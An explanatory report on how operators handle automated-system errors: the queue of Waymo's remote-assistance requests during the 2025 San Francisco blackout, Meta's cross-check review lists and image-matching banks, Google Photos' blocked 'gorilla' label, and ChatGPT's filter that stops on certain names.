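Waymo keeps its request numbers secret, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars each send 2 requests an hour and an assistant needs 30 seconds for each request. That makes 1,600 requests an hour, or 800 minutes of work, which keeps about 13 people busy. If 20 people are on duty and the cars send their requests independently of one another, more than 20 requests need attention at the same moment only about 3 percent of the time, and the extra ones wait a few seconds.

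Then the power goes out, and each car sends 12 requests an hour. The total rises to 9,600 an hour, which would take 80 people to answer. The 20 people on duty can answer 2,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 7,200 requests an hour.

The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car doesn't reach another dark junction and make a new request. Suppose each car drives for an average of five minutes between an answer and its next request. The 20 assistants release 2,400 cars an hour, and 200 moving cars make 2,400 new requests in that time. The queue therefore levels off with about 200 cars moving and 600 standing, each for about 15 minutes at a time. It would get most of the way to that level within 15 minutes. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave half the fleet standing.

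On a normal day, robotaxis need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch, so their requests are spread over the hour. A blackout causes the same problem at every junction in the area, so many cars request help at once. A company that staffs for the average, even with a comfortable margin, will run short of staff when a stopped car does the most harm.

Unlike posts in Meta's review backlogs, waiting cars can also block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. If remote assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting. Smith wrote that he had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and that these could make delays escalate beyond what a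 staff shortage alone would cause. He acknowledged that he was speculating about Waymo's case.

Other companies described measures that would limit such a jam. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its assistants' workload and makes fewer cars available when they are overloaded. Neither company has published evidence of how its measures work in a citywide emergency. A robotaxi on a crowded city street may also find nowhere to pull over.

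### Was it the software, the staffing or the management?

Waymo said it had written its rules for requesting confirmation during its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution". The rules had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. By Waymo's account, the cars could handle dark signals but requested confirmation too often.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. In his view, Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having problems.

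The timing partly supports him. By Waymo's account, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. At the March hearing, Waymo attributed the delay to PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return and to its own protocol of getting passengers to their destinations before pausing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. The city disagrees, and its dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. Their calls show that individual cars were in the way by then, but not that the queue was already overloaded.

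The two explanations are compatible, since too many requests and too few people to answer them produce the same backlog. The company controlled both the number of requests and the number of people. It also decided when to stop the fleet, which was the only measure that didn't depend on the queue.

Smith raised a third possibility, that wireless networks had failed and cut the cars off from their remote assistants. The blackout knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has blamed the volume of requests and has not mentioned lost connections. Its account fits the high share of stops that ended with the car driving on, but outsiders can't rule out that poor reception lengthened some waits.

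Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the federal road safety regulator, said the federal government "needs to regulate remote operations" and should make sure that companies have backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. Her comments appeared in a Reuters report that Insurance Journal ran as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman both wanted additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. The queue arithmetic supports this, because a fleet ten times the size with ten times the staff would leave ten times as many cars standing in the same city.

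### What changed in 2026

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark signals. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. One person's entry on a map can replace thousands of separate confirmations, much as a closure in Waze redirects every driver. In the invented example, cutting requests from 12 an hour back to 2 would clear the queue without adding assistants. The cars would also cross more dark junctions without a human check, so the fix relies on Waymo being right that most of those checks were unnecessary.

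Waymo also reported more training for hotline staff, a system for ranking urgent problems and better staffing during major incidents. It did not tell the supervisors, San Francisco's elected legislators, the number of additional staff.

New state rules mainly address the city's complaints. A California law required robotaxi companies, by July 1, 2026, to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the same limit in its regulations. Local emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that companies must report immobilised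 vehicles and that the DMV may restrict the size of a fleet. The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to cars waiting in the assistance queue. In Washington, Markey's office announced a bill that covers the location, qualifications and network delay of remote assistants and includes reporting requirements.

After the July 4 fireworks, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park in the north of San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. As in the blackout, one event disabled many cars at once, but this time battery charge and tow trucks were in short supply, so a map entry for blackouts could not have helped.

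In November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Video showed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Later that month, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. An officer's hand signal is also an override, which drivers have to obey in any long blackout. Police had directed traffic at some San Francisco junctions during the December blackout.

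Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that a storm flooded streets in the city on November 18, 2026, and that several robotaxis caused traffic jams when they could not get through. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The disruption appears to have been much smaller than in December 2025, which may reflect the earlier decision to take cars off the road. The storm, unlike the substation fire, had also been forecast, so Waymo could prepare for it.

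## Meta's cross-check lists

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses machine learning systems and human reviewers to find posts that break its rules, and normally removes those posts immediately. For certain accounts and posts, its cross-check program delays removal until someone reviews the post again. Meta created the program to prevent false positives.

Most of the published numbers on cross-check come from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took up cross-check after The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that the program exempted influential users from normal moderation. The Journal's report used documents from the former employee Frances Haugen. Meta answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions fully, 11 partly and 5 not at all. Meta supplied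 the numbers, which describe the program as it ran in 2021 and 2022.

At that time Meta made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, mostly to remove a post or cover it with a warning screen. The Board noted that at that volume, even a system that was right 99 percent of the time would make a million mistakes a day. The 99 percent figure is an illustration, because Meta was still developing a way to measure false positives across the whole system.

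When software or a reviewer marks a post for removal, Meta's system first checks for a technical correction, an exemption that cancels the removal. If it finds none, it checks whether the account is on a cross-check list and whether a ranking algorithm rates the post as worth further review. Teams that handle government requests can skip these checks and remove a post at once, whoever published it.

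### Guaranteed review for listed accounts

The original form of cross-check covers listed accounts. Meta renamed it from Early Response Secondary Review to Sensitive Entity Secondary Review in April 2024. In October 2021 the lists held about 660,000 users, pages and other entities, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included politicians, news publishers, valuable advertisers and human rights defenders.

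A flagged post from one of these accounts can go through five reviews:

1. Software or an ordinary reviewer decides that the post breaks a rule.
2. A regional "Market Team", whose members know the language and the country, reviews it.
3. The Early Response Team, which has more expertise in Meta's policies, reviews it. This is the first team that can authorize a removal.
4. If the case is difficult or risky for the company, that team reviews it again with subject experts and with policy, communications and legal staff.
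5. In rare cases, Meta's senior leadership decides.

Throughout this process, the post stays online and users can share it. If any reviewer finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up for good.

This design strongly favours leaving posts up. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer is wrong in 10 percent of cases, independently of the others, and that two extra reviewers must both find a violation before Meta can remove a post. A harmless post comes down only if both reviewers are wrong, which happens in 1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1). A post that breaks the rules stays up if either reviewer misses the violation, which happens in 19 percent of cases (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). With four extra reviewers, the figures are 0.01 percent and 34 percent.

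Real reviewers are less independent than this. The Early Response Team has no regional or language expertise and relies on the Market Team's translations and notes, so it may well repeat the Market Team's mistakes. That weakens both effects, but the process is still biased in the same direction.

The Early Response Team can also apply rules that ordinary reviewers can't. It can leave up a post that breaks a rule if the post is newsworthy or doesn't violate the rule's intent. Cross-check sent only about 0.01 percent of the content Meta flagged to reviewers with these powers. The Oversight Board therefore called it misleading for Meta to say that the same policies applied to everyone.

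### Extra review for posts an algorithm picks

In 2021 Meta added a second form, General Secondary Review, which can protect any user's post. Software called the cross-check ranker scores each flagged post by how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be wrong, how many people the post may reach and how sensitive the account is. The topic and the account count the most. High-scoring posts stay online and wait in a queue for the Market Teams to review.

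Those teams have to review posts from listed accounts first, so they review the posts picked by the ranker in whatever time is left. Outside contractors review some of these posts when Meta makes contractors available. If nobody reviews a post within two to four days, it "times out" of the queue and Meta carries out the original removal.

Posts from listed accounts had no such time limit in 2022. Under the two defaults, a shortage of reviewers meant that rule-breaking posts by celebrities stayed up longer and harmless posts by ordinary users came down without review.

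### Technical corrections

A technical correction exempts a particular account from a specific rule. Meta gives the example of reputable publishers that its software wrongly flags as spammers because they post so often. The correction applies instantly and without review, because Meta has decided in advance that a violation is very unlikely.

Meta told the Board that it applied about a thousand technical corrections a day, mainly to rules on spam, inauthentic behaviour and impersonation. It said four were active in September 2022. Each presumably covered many accounts, since together they blocked so many removals, but Meta did not disclose how many accounts benefited.

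Before Meta tightened its controls, different teams could give the same account different corrections. Meta acknowledged that these sometimes combined to exempt an account unintentionally from "a wide variety of enforcement actions". One team might have exempted a news page from the spam rules while another exempted it from the impersonation rules, each for a good reason and without knowing about the other. An audit that looks at one correction at a time would miss this, so someone has to list all of each account's exemptions.

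### How rare these overrides were

Meta said in 2021 that it reviewed several thousand cross-check cases a day. If it reviewed 5,000 and overturned every one, it would have changed 0.005 percent of its 100 million daily enforcement attempts. The thousand technical corrections add another 0.001 percent. Meta gave the Board a share of 0.01 percent, which implies perhaps 10,000 cases a day, but even if Meta overturned all of them, the override rate would still have been about 0.01 percent.

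According to the Oversight Board, reviewers found 30 to 90 percent of the cross-checked posts from listed accounts harmless after all, depending on the period. For posts picked by the ranker, the rate was about 80 percent in February 2022 and about 70 percent from March to May. These figures don't measure how often Meta's removals are wrong in general, because cross-check selects doubtful or sensitive cases.

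### How long posts waited

Meta's target for the Market Team's review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. In practice, a final decision on a listed account's post took more than five days on average, with averages of about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait in the data was 222 days.

These averages are hard to reconcile. The United States and Canada accounted for 42 percent of the posts reviewed for listed accounts. If those posts took 12 days on average, they alone would add about five days (0.42 × 12) to the overall mean, so the mean could be near five only if reviewers decided all the others almost at once. Either the true mean was well above five days or the figures cover different periods. A few very long waits can also raise a mean a great deal, so a typical post may have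 waited less than the mean. The Board asked Meta to publish medians as well.

Meta said it had never intended to have a constant backlog and that the waiting posts were probably of low severity. As with the stranded robotaxis, more cases arrived than the staff could handle, but these delays could last for months without anyone outside the company noticing.

Meta says that "most views happen when content is fresh", so when a post is removed after five days, most of the people who will ever see it already have. Leaving a fast-spreading post up while it waits for review therefore has almost the same effect as deciding to keep it up.

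### What an overturn proves

Meta called the overturn rate the "efficacy rate" of cross-check and wanted it to be high, reasoning that if reviewers never overturned anything, the program would be checking the wrong posts. By that standard, review of listed accounts did well in some periods and badly in others. At a rate of 90 percent, one in ten delayed posts broke the rules, compared with seven in ten at a rate of 30 percent. The posts that broke the rules stayed online while they waited for review.

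The Oversight Board recommended that Meta use these rates to adjust its defaults, for example by carrying out the original decision sooner for types of violation where reviewers seldom overturn it. Meta refused, because basing new decisions on past rates could presume a violation before the review. But a person or an automated system has already found a violation in each of these cases, so leaving the post up presumes instead that the first decision was wrong.

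A high overturn rate doesn't prove that the second decision was right. Meta's own research listed "incorrect overturns" as one reason users saw rule-breaking posts through cross-check. Some overturns may also have happened because the second reviewer could apply an exception that the first could not, in which case neither made a mistake. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

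### Posts removed without a second look

Reviewers found 70 to 80 percent of the ranker's picks harmless, so Meta may have been removing thousands of harmless posts that timed out because nobody had time to look at them.

The number of wrongful removals depends on how similar the reviewed and unreviewed posts were. Suppose the ranker queues 1,000 posts, and reviewers check 400 and find 300 of them, or 75 percent, harmless. The other 600 time out. If 75 percent of those are harmless too, Meta wrongly removes 450 posts. But reviewers are supposed to take the highest-ranked posts first, and a high probability that the flag is wrong raises a post's rank. If only 40 percent of the remaining posts are harmless, Meta wrongly removes 240.

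The bias could also be small or be in the opposite direction. The ranker gives more weight to the topic and the account than to the chance of a mistake. Queues may also overflow most where Meta has few reviewers, and its software may make more mistakes there because it handles the local language poorly.

The Board wrote that Meta was very probably removing a significant number of harmless posts through time-outs, and this seems right under any plausible assumption. It also suggested that most of the posts that timed out were harmless, but the data can't establish this. Meta could find out by having staff review a random sample of posts just before they time out.

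### Who joined the lists and who left

Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the cross-check lists. After that, Meta says, any employee could propose an account, but only a designated group could add it. According to the Oversight Board, a member of that group could still add one without a second person's approval.

Meta also considered how much trouble a mistake would cause the company. Its highest severity tag meant that a mistake might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. One criterion for businesses was how much they spent or earned on Meta's platforms. A dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials were on the lists, but Meta had no comprehensive way to identify the journalists and human rights defenders in a given country who needed protection.

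In 2022 Meta introduced general rules for adding and removing accounts. The tag that put an account on a list normally expired after a year, but Meta could set a shorter period. For example, the tag for an athlete added for the Olympic Games could expire soon after the Games ended. Tags for government and civic accounts had no default expiry. In 2023 Meta said that it audited most entries every year but checked a small group of former officials and other civic figures only every three years, because their reach and newsworthiness changed little.

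Fame is only one reason for an exemption, so an account's entry can become outdated if the account starts breaking the rules, even if its owner stays as prominent as ever. The Board found no indication that Meta considered an account's record of violations when it drew up or maintained the lists. Meta later agreed to treat violations as a reason to audit an account sooner, but said that violations alone were not enough to remove it from the list.

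### The Neymar case

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without that person's consent. The images stayed up for more than a day. According to The Guardian, an internal Meta review found that people had viewed them 56 million times before the company removed them. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog in cross-check.

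The Oversight Board found it difficult to understand how such a post, from an account with more than 100 million followers, had not gone to the front of the queue. Part of the reason may be that Neymar posted it in 2019, and Meta says it began ranking most of the queue by risk in 2020.

Better ranking would have shortened the wait, but even if the Market Team had met Meta's shortest target of 12 hours, the images would have stayed online during the hours when a post gets most of its views. Only a different default, such as hiding the images until someone had reviewed them, would have prevented most of the harm.

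Meta also softened the penalty. It told the Board that it would normally have disabled the account, but that it had only removed the content. Meta later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook. This doesn't prove that commercial interests influenced the penalty, and one case can't show how common such leniency was. When the Board asked how penalties for listed and unlisted accounts compared, Meta said it had no statistically significant data.

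### Meta's defence and the Board's criticism

Meta defends cross-check as protection against rare but serious mistakes. At its scale, some wrongful removals are inevitable, and one that hits a large page or group can affect millions of people. The company also points to journalists in conflict zones, whose reports on armed groups can be mistaken for support, and to dissidents whose opponents try to silence them with mass complaints. It acknowledges that the program also helps it manage relations with business partners. Only a tiny share of flagged posts goes through cross-check, and Meta says reviewers apply the same rules to them as to everyone else's posts.

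The high overturn rate for the ranker's picks supports part of this argument, since it suggests that first decisions on difficult posts are often wrong. It gives less support to the lists, because if first decisions are unreliable, ordinary users need protection too, and the ranker can provide it without anyone having to predict who will post something important.

The Oversight Board accepted that Meta needed some way to catch mistakes. Its main objection was that the lists seemed to serve business interests more than the vulnerable speakers Meta emphasized. It noted that the United States and Canada had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but 20 percent of the listed accounts and 42 percent of the posts reviewed for them. Meta's average revenue per person there was about 12 times as high as in the Asia-Pacific region.

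These figures fit the Board's explanation, but they could also partly reflect where globally famous people and organizations are based. The lists themselves would help settle the question, but Meta refused to hand them over, citing user privacy. Almost five months after the first request, it supplied only limited data about each entry, such as the type of account and its country. For a quarter of the listed Instagram accounts, the data showed little more than that the accounts existed.

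Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing false positives more important than limiting views of rule-breaking posts, because of the "perception of censorship". A delay in removing a post benefits the owner of a listed account but harms anyone the post harasses or exposes. Neither Meta nor the Board could properly weigh that benefit against the harm without knowing how many people had seen rule-breaking posts during the delay.

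### Meta's response in 2023

The Board made 32 recommendations, which don't bind Meta. In March 2023 Meta agreed to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, declined 5 and said it would assess the feasibility of one.

Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly, or to tell users who reported a post that the account had special protection. It argued that hackers would target marked accounts, knowing that whatever they posted would stay up for a while. The Board had considered this risk and thought Meta could manage it with better account security, especially since many people already assume celebrities are on the lists.

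Meta also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review. That figure would have been the most direct measure of the program's harm to other users.

Meta said that it already removed "extremely high severity content" before the extra review and would continue to do so. Three months earlier, the Board had written that flagged posts remained fully accessible until the review was over. Meta did not say when it had begun this practice, so it may have been new, or it may have covered too few posts for the Board to mention.

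Meta also promised to eliminate the backlog for listed accounts. It said it would explore letting their posts time out during a surge, as posts selected by the ranker already did, and revert to the previous decision. This would have removed the most important difference between the two queues. The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had cleared the backlogs for listed accounts and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half.

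### What had changed by 2026

Meta described its progress in a March 2026 report on the second half of 2025. The table compares Meta's answers to some of the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer in March 2023 | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons | Agreed in part | Still assessing feasibility |
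| Publish clear criteria for the lists | Agreed in part | Still refining the criteria |
| Require more than one employee to approve a new entry | Agreed in part | Still deciding which teams should review entries |
| Audit every entry at least once a year | Agreed in part | Complete, according to Meta |
| Use overturn rates to adjust waiting times and defaults | Agreed in part | Complete, according to Meta, with a dashboard that tracks the rates |
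| Publish overturn rates and decision times | Agreed in part | Still validating the data |
| Publish views of rule-breaking posts during the wait | Declined | No further action |

Meta made the most concrete progress on stale entries. Software now sends listed accounts for re-evaluation before their entries expire. It also identifies accounts with frequent confirmed violations so that staff can consider taking them off the list early. This process has replaced the annual check for accounts that Meta had often punished by mistake. Like Waze's traffic check on road closures, it uses new data to test an earlier human decision, but at Meta a person makes the final choice.

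Meta had also begun to review the government and civic accounts, using specialists from outside the teams that usually choose them. These were the entries that had no default expiry in 2022. A single review will remove the entries that are stale now, but stale entries will accumulate again unless Meta repeats it.

More than three years after the opinion, Meta was still checking its data before deciding how to publish the overturn rates and waiting times. The averages of 5, 12 and 17 days therefore appear to be the latest public figures, although Meta has since cleared the backlog that caused those delays.

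Meta has also put more money into another safeguard, Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. According to Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, it did so after asking the Board in March 2025 how to extend cross-check to more users. If three independent reviewers are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent, whether the post is harmless or not. In the earlier example with two extra reviews, Meta wrongly removed 1 percent of harmless posts but left up 19 percent of posts that broke the rules. Voting protects harmless posts slightly less well and catches far more violations, but it needs at least two reviewers for every case.

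Meta has changed the system that cross-check corrects. In 2025 it said it would stop scanning proactively for less severe violations and focus its automated systems on matters such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said its earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no error rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes how the company began introducing more advanced AI for enforcement that year. The figure of 100 million enforcement attempts a day is therefore probably out of date. Fewer automated removals should mean fewer mistakes for cross-check to catch, but Meta said in March 2026 that it was still expanding the program.

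## Banned images, labels and names

Meta's cross-check shields chosen accounts from removal. Meta also keeps lists of banned images, which it removes wherever they appear, and other companies keep similar lists of words. These lists work faster than cross-check because nobody reviews each case, but a mistaken entry causes an error every time something matches it.

### How Meta's image banks work

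Meta calls its lists of known images and videos Media Matching Service banks. When a reviewer finds a picture that breaks the rules, the picture can go into a bank. Software converts it into a hash, a string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for other pictures with a matching hash.

To make one simple kind of fingerprint, software shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records a 1 for each square that is lighter than average and a 0 for each that is darker. A copy in another size gives almost the same 64 digits, so the software can treat two pictures as the same if, say, five or fewer digits differ. Real systems are more elaborate, but their fingerprints also describe only the image, not the caption or the reason for posting. A militia's poster therefore gets the same fingerprint whether a supporter or a journalist exposing the group posts it.

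Each bank enforces all or part of one policy, such as the hate speech policy. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning screen or ignore them, in which case the bank is an exemption list. Meta can check pictures against a bank as users upload them or search existing posts for matches, so a new entry can lead to the removal of posts from years before.

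### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. In January 2022, Meta removed the comment because the cartoon matched an entry in a bank of images associated with criminal organizations. Only three people had viewed the comment, and nobody had reported it.

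Meta told the Oversight Board that a human reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. Meta also said that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter a bank under this policy. If both statements are accurate, two people made the same mistake. This is plausible, because the picture was violent and had an official-looking crest, and whatever misled one reviewer could easily have misled the other.

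The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement. Meta later conceded that it had been wrong both times. It restored the comment about a month after removing it, once the Board had selected the case.

The bank had also removed identical posts by other people. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210, or 98 percent. The user whose case reached the Board was presumably among the five who lost.

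Meta spent a long time verifying the total number of removals, then barred the Board from publishing it, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the banks. If one in 20 affected users appealed, for example, the entry removed about 4,300 posts.

### Why 210 successful appeals left the entry in place

Reviewers consider appeals one post at a time, so each successful appeal restored a single post and left the cartoon in the bank of banned images. The software would still remove the cartoon when the next person posted it.

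Meta had a system that raised an alert when users won many appeals against the same bank entry. It sent an alert about this entry to an engineering team at around the time of the removals, but nobody had reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta said that some delay was normal but did not say when it would have dealt with the alert. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had passed the alert on to the people who judge content.

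While the alert waited, the bank continued to remove the cartoon, whereas posts from listed accounts stayed online during a cross-check backlog.

### What Meta changed

The Board asked Meta to re-examine bank entries that lead to many successful appeals, to set a time limit for removing incorrect entries, and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes the company's response.

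Some teams that run banks had adopted an "appeals circuit breaker", and Meta expected more to follow. The breaker suspends an entry after a few successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough, and staff then review the entry. Meta did not publish the thresholds. If the breaker tripped after ten successes, it would have suspended the cartoon at about the eleventh appeal. The entry would then have stayed inactive until an engineer or reviewer dealt with it, which is a better default when nearly everyone who complains is right. Staff can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which should prevent a later reviewer's mistake from restarting the removals.

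Meta said that for some established banks, staff pull out entries with many appeals within 48 hours for possible review. It would not set one limit for all banks, because different teams run them for different purposes. It said only that it typically has a set period for removing content from a bank, and that this period varies by policy area.

Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that the figures would mislead without context because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the Colombian case, however, the later step corrected 210 posts without fixing the cause. The circuit breaker has a similar weakness, because it relies on users to notice a removal and appeal. A user whose comment reached three people in 16 months might well do neither.

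Outsiders know little else about the banks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) told the Board that Meta also takes part in a database of fingerprints shared by technology companies to detect terrorist content. CDT said it was unclear whether Meta's own banks include those entries. A wrong entry in a shared database could cause removals on several platforms at once.

Two later cases before the Board show other ways such removals go wrong. In one, Instagram removed a London rapper's track over fears of gang violence. Staff deleted 52 posts by hand, and automated systems made another 112 removals, according to a press report reposted by Androbreak. The rapper won an appeal, but a week later Instagram removed the track again after another police request. The appeal reviewer had less authority than the team that imposed the ban. The Board ruled that the removals were a mistake.

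The other case concerned a missing entry. A user reported an explicit AI-generated image of a female public figure, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review and automatically closed the user's appeal too. Meta removed the image and added it to a bank only after the Board selected the case, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). The Board's attention had also prompted Meta to correct the bank in the Colombian case, but the Board can take only a tiny share of the disputes users bring to it.

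### The missing gorillas in Google Photos

Google Photos labels what is in users' pictures so that users can search for "dog" or "beach". A couple of months after the app's release in May 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized, stopped the app from applying that label to anything and promised to fix the problem. Two former employees later said that the company had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had asked too few staff to test it before the launch.

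The block was still there eight years later, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas* (2023). The newspaper searched a collection of 44 images in four companies' apps, with these results:

| App | Most other animals | Gorillas and other apes and monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found | Nothing |
| Apple Photos | Found | Nothing, except pictures that contained the written word, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape |
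| Amazon Photos | Found, mixed with other animals | Found, mixed with other primates |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing |

Google confirmed that it had prevented its app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Apple would not comment, but its app's results suggest that it had done the same. Both apps did find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans.

The reporters also tried Google Lens, which searches the web with a photo. Lens suggested a breed when they showed it a dog. It gave no name for a gorilla, but it offered similar pictures of other gorillas. The software could apparently recognize the animal, and the company had suppressed only the word.

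No news outlet appears to have repeated the 2023 test. The Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit text, describes the block as nearly a decade old, but it links to that test and mentions no newer one. Google has since rebuilt the search function around its Gemini models. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reported in March that Google had promised a switch to bring back the classic version. The new search may not depend on the old labels, so the 2023 result can't be assumed to apply to it. Whether the block survives in either version is unconfirmed.

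### Why better models did not end the block

Google told the Times that the benefit of these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after 2015, also supported removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while". She said that people rarely need the label and that, with billions of users, even a mistake that happens to one person in a billion will be noticed.

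A rough calculation supports her. *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024) reports that nearly half a billion people search in Google Photos every month. Suppose each adds ten photos of people a month, or about 5 billion in total. A model that mislabels one in a billion would still produce about five of these insults a month, and any one could become news.

Google would also struggle to prove that its error rate was that low. If a test of n photos turns up no errors, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, Google would need to test about 3 billion photos of people without an error. Even if a new model were a hundred times better than the old one, Google could still lack firm enough evidence to lift the block.

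The incentives also favor keeping the block. A user who searches for a gorilla and finds nothing is mildly annoyed at most. A manager who restored the label would get little credit if it worked and much of the blame if it failed. The block has no expiry date, so it stays until someone decides to take that risk.

With the label switched off, Google also gets no complaints that would show how well the current model performs. It could have the model assign the label without displaying it and have people check a sample, though users may not want strangers looking through their private photos. The Times wrote that Google had worked on the technology internally but had never let users judge the results.

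Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared for their reputations. He also worried about other uses of the technology, since blocking a label hides only one symptom. Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, according to a person familiar with the matter. Google fixed the problem before it reached customers. The Google Photos blocklist could not have helped because it covered only that app's labels.

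Google has not always been willing to intervene by hand. In 2004, when an antisemitic site came first in a search for "Jew", a spokesperson said that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes". Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor whose name ChatGPT would not say, recalled the episode in *The Words That Stop ChatGPT in Its Tracks* (2024), an essay for The Atlantic later reprinted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He argued that people have since come to rely on such systems more and to see bad results as more dangerous.

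### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Reporters and users soon found more names that had the same effect. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* added two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The list in Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) also included the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the Italian privacy regulator Guido Scorza and the television presenter David Faber.

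The version of its models that OpenAI sells to software developers could write the names, so the block was a separate filter in ChatGPT. Zittrain observed that the filter sometimes cut an answer off mid-word. He thought OpenAI might check text as it appears on the screen because holding back every answer for a check would slow the chatbot.

Hood's name was probably the first entry. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT falsely stated in 2023 that he had been found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. Hood threatened to sue. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended that April, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. About a month after the threat, a reader of the blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT failed when handling Hood's name.

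Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation about the filter's origin as fact. OpenAI has since told Zittrain that the filter was a patch from early 2023, which fits Ars Technica's date but doesn't confirm that Hood was the reason.

OpenAI also told Zittrain that it blocks a tiny number of names, either because someone made a privacy request or because the model repeatedly generates false claims about the person. Zittrain had never complained, but around 2023 the company spot-checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors, and whoever did the checking saw enough fabrications to block his name. Turley had complained in public that the chatbot had generated a false sexual harassment allegation against him, but he told 404 Media that OpenAI never contacted him. Ars Technica found that the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for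 defamation in 2023, did not trigger the filter, so a lawsuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for a name to be blocked.

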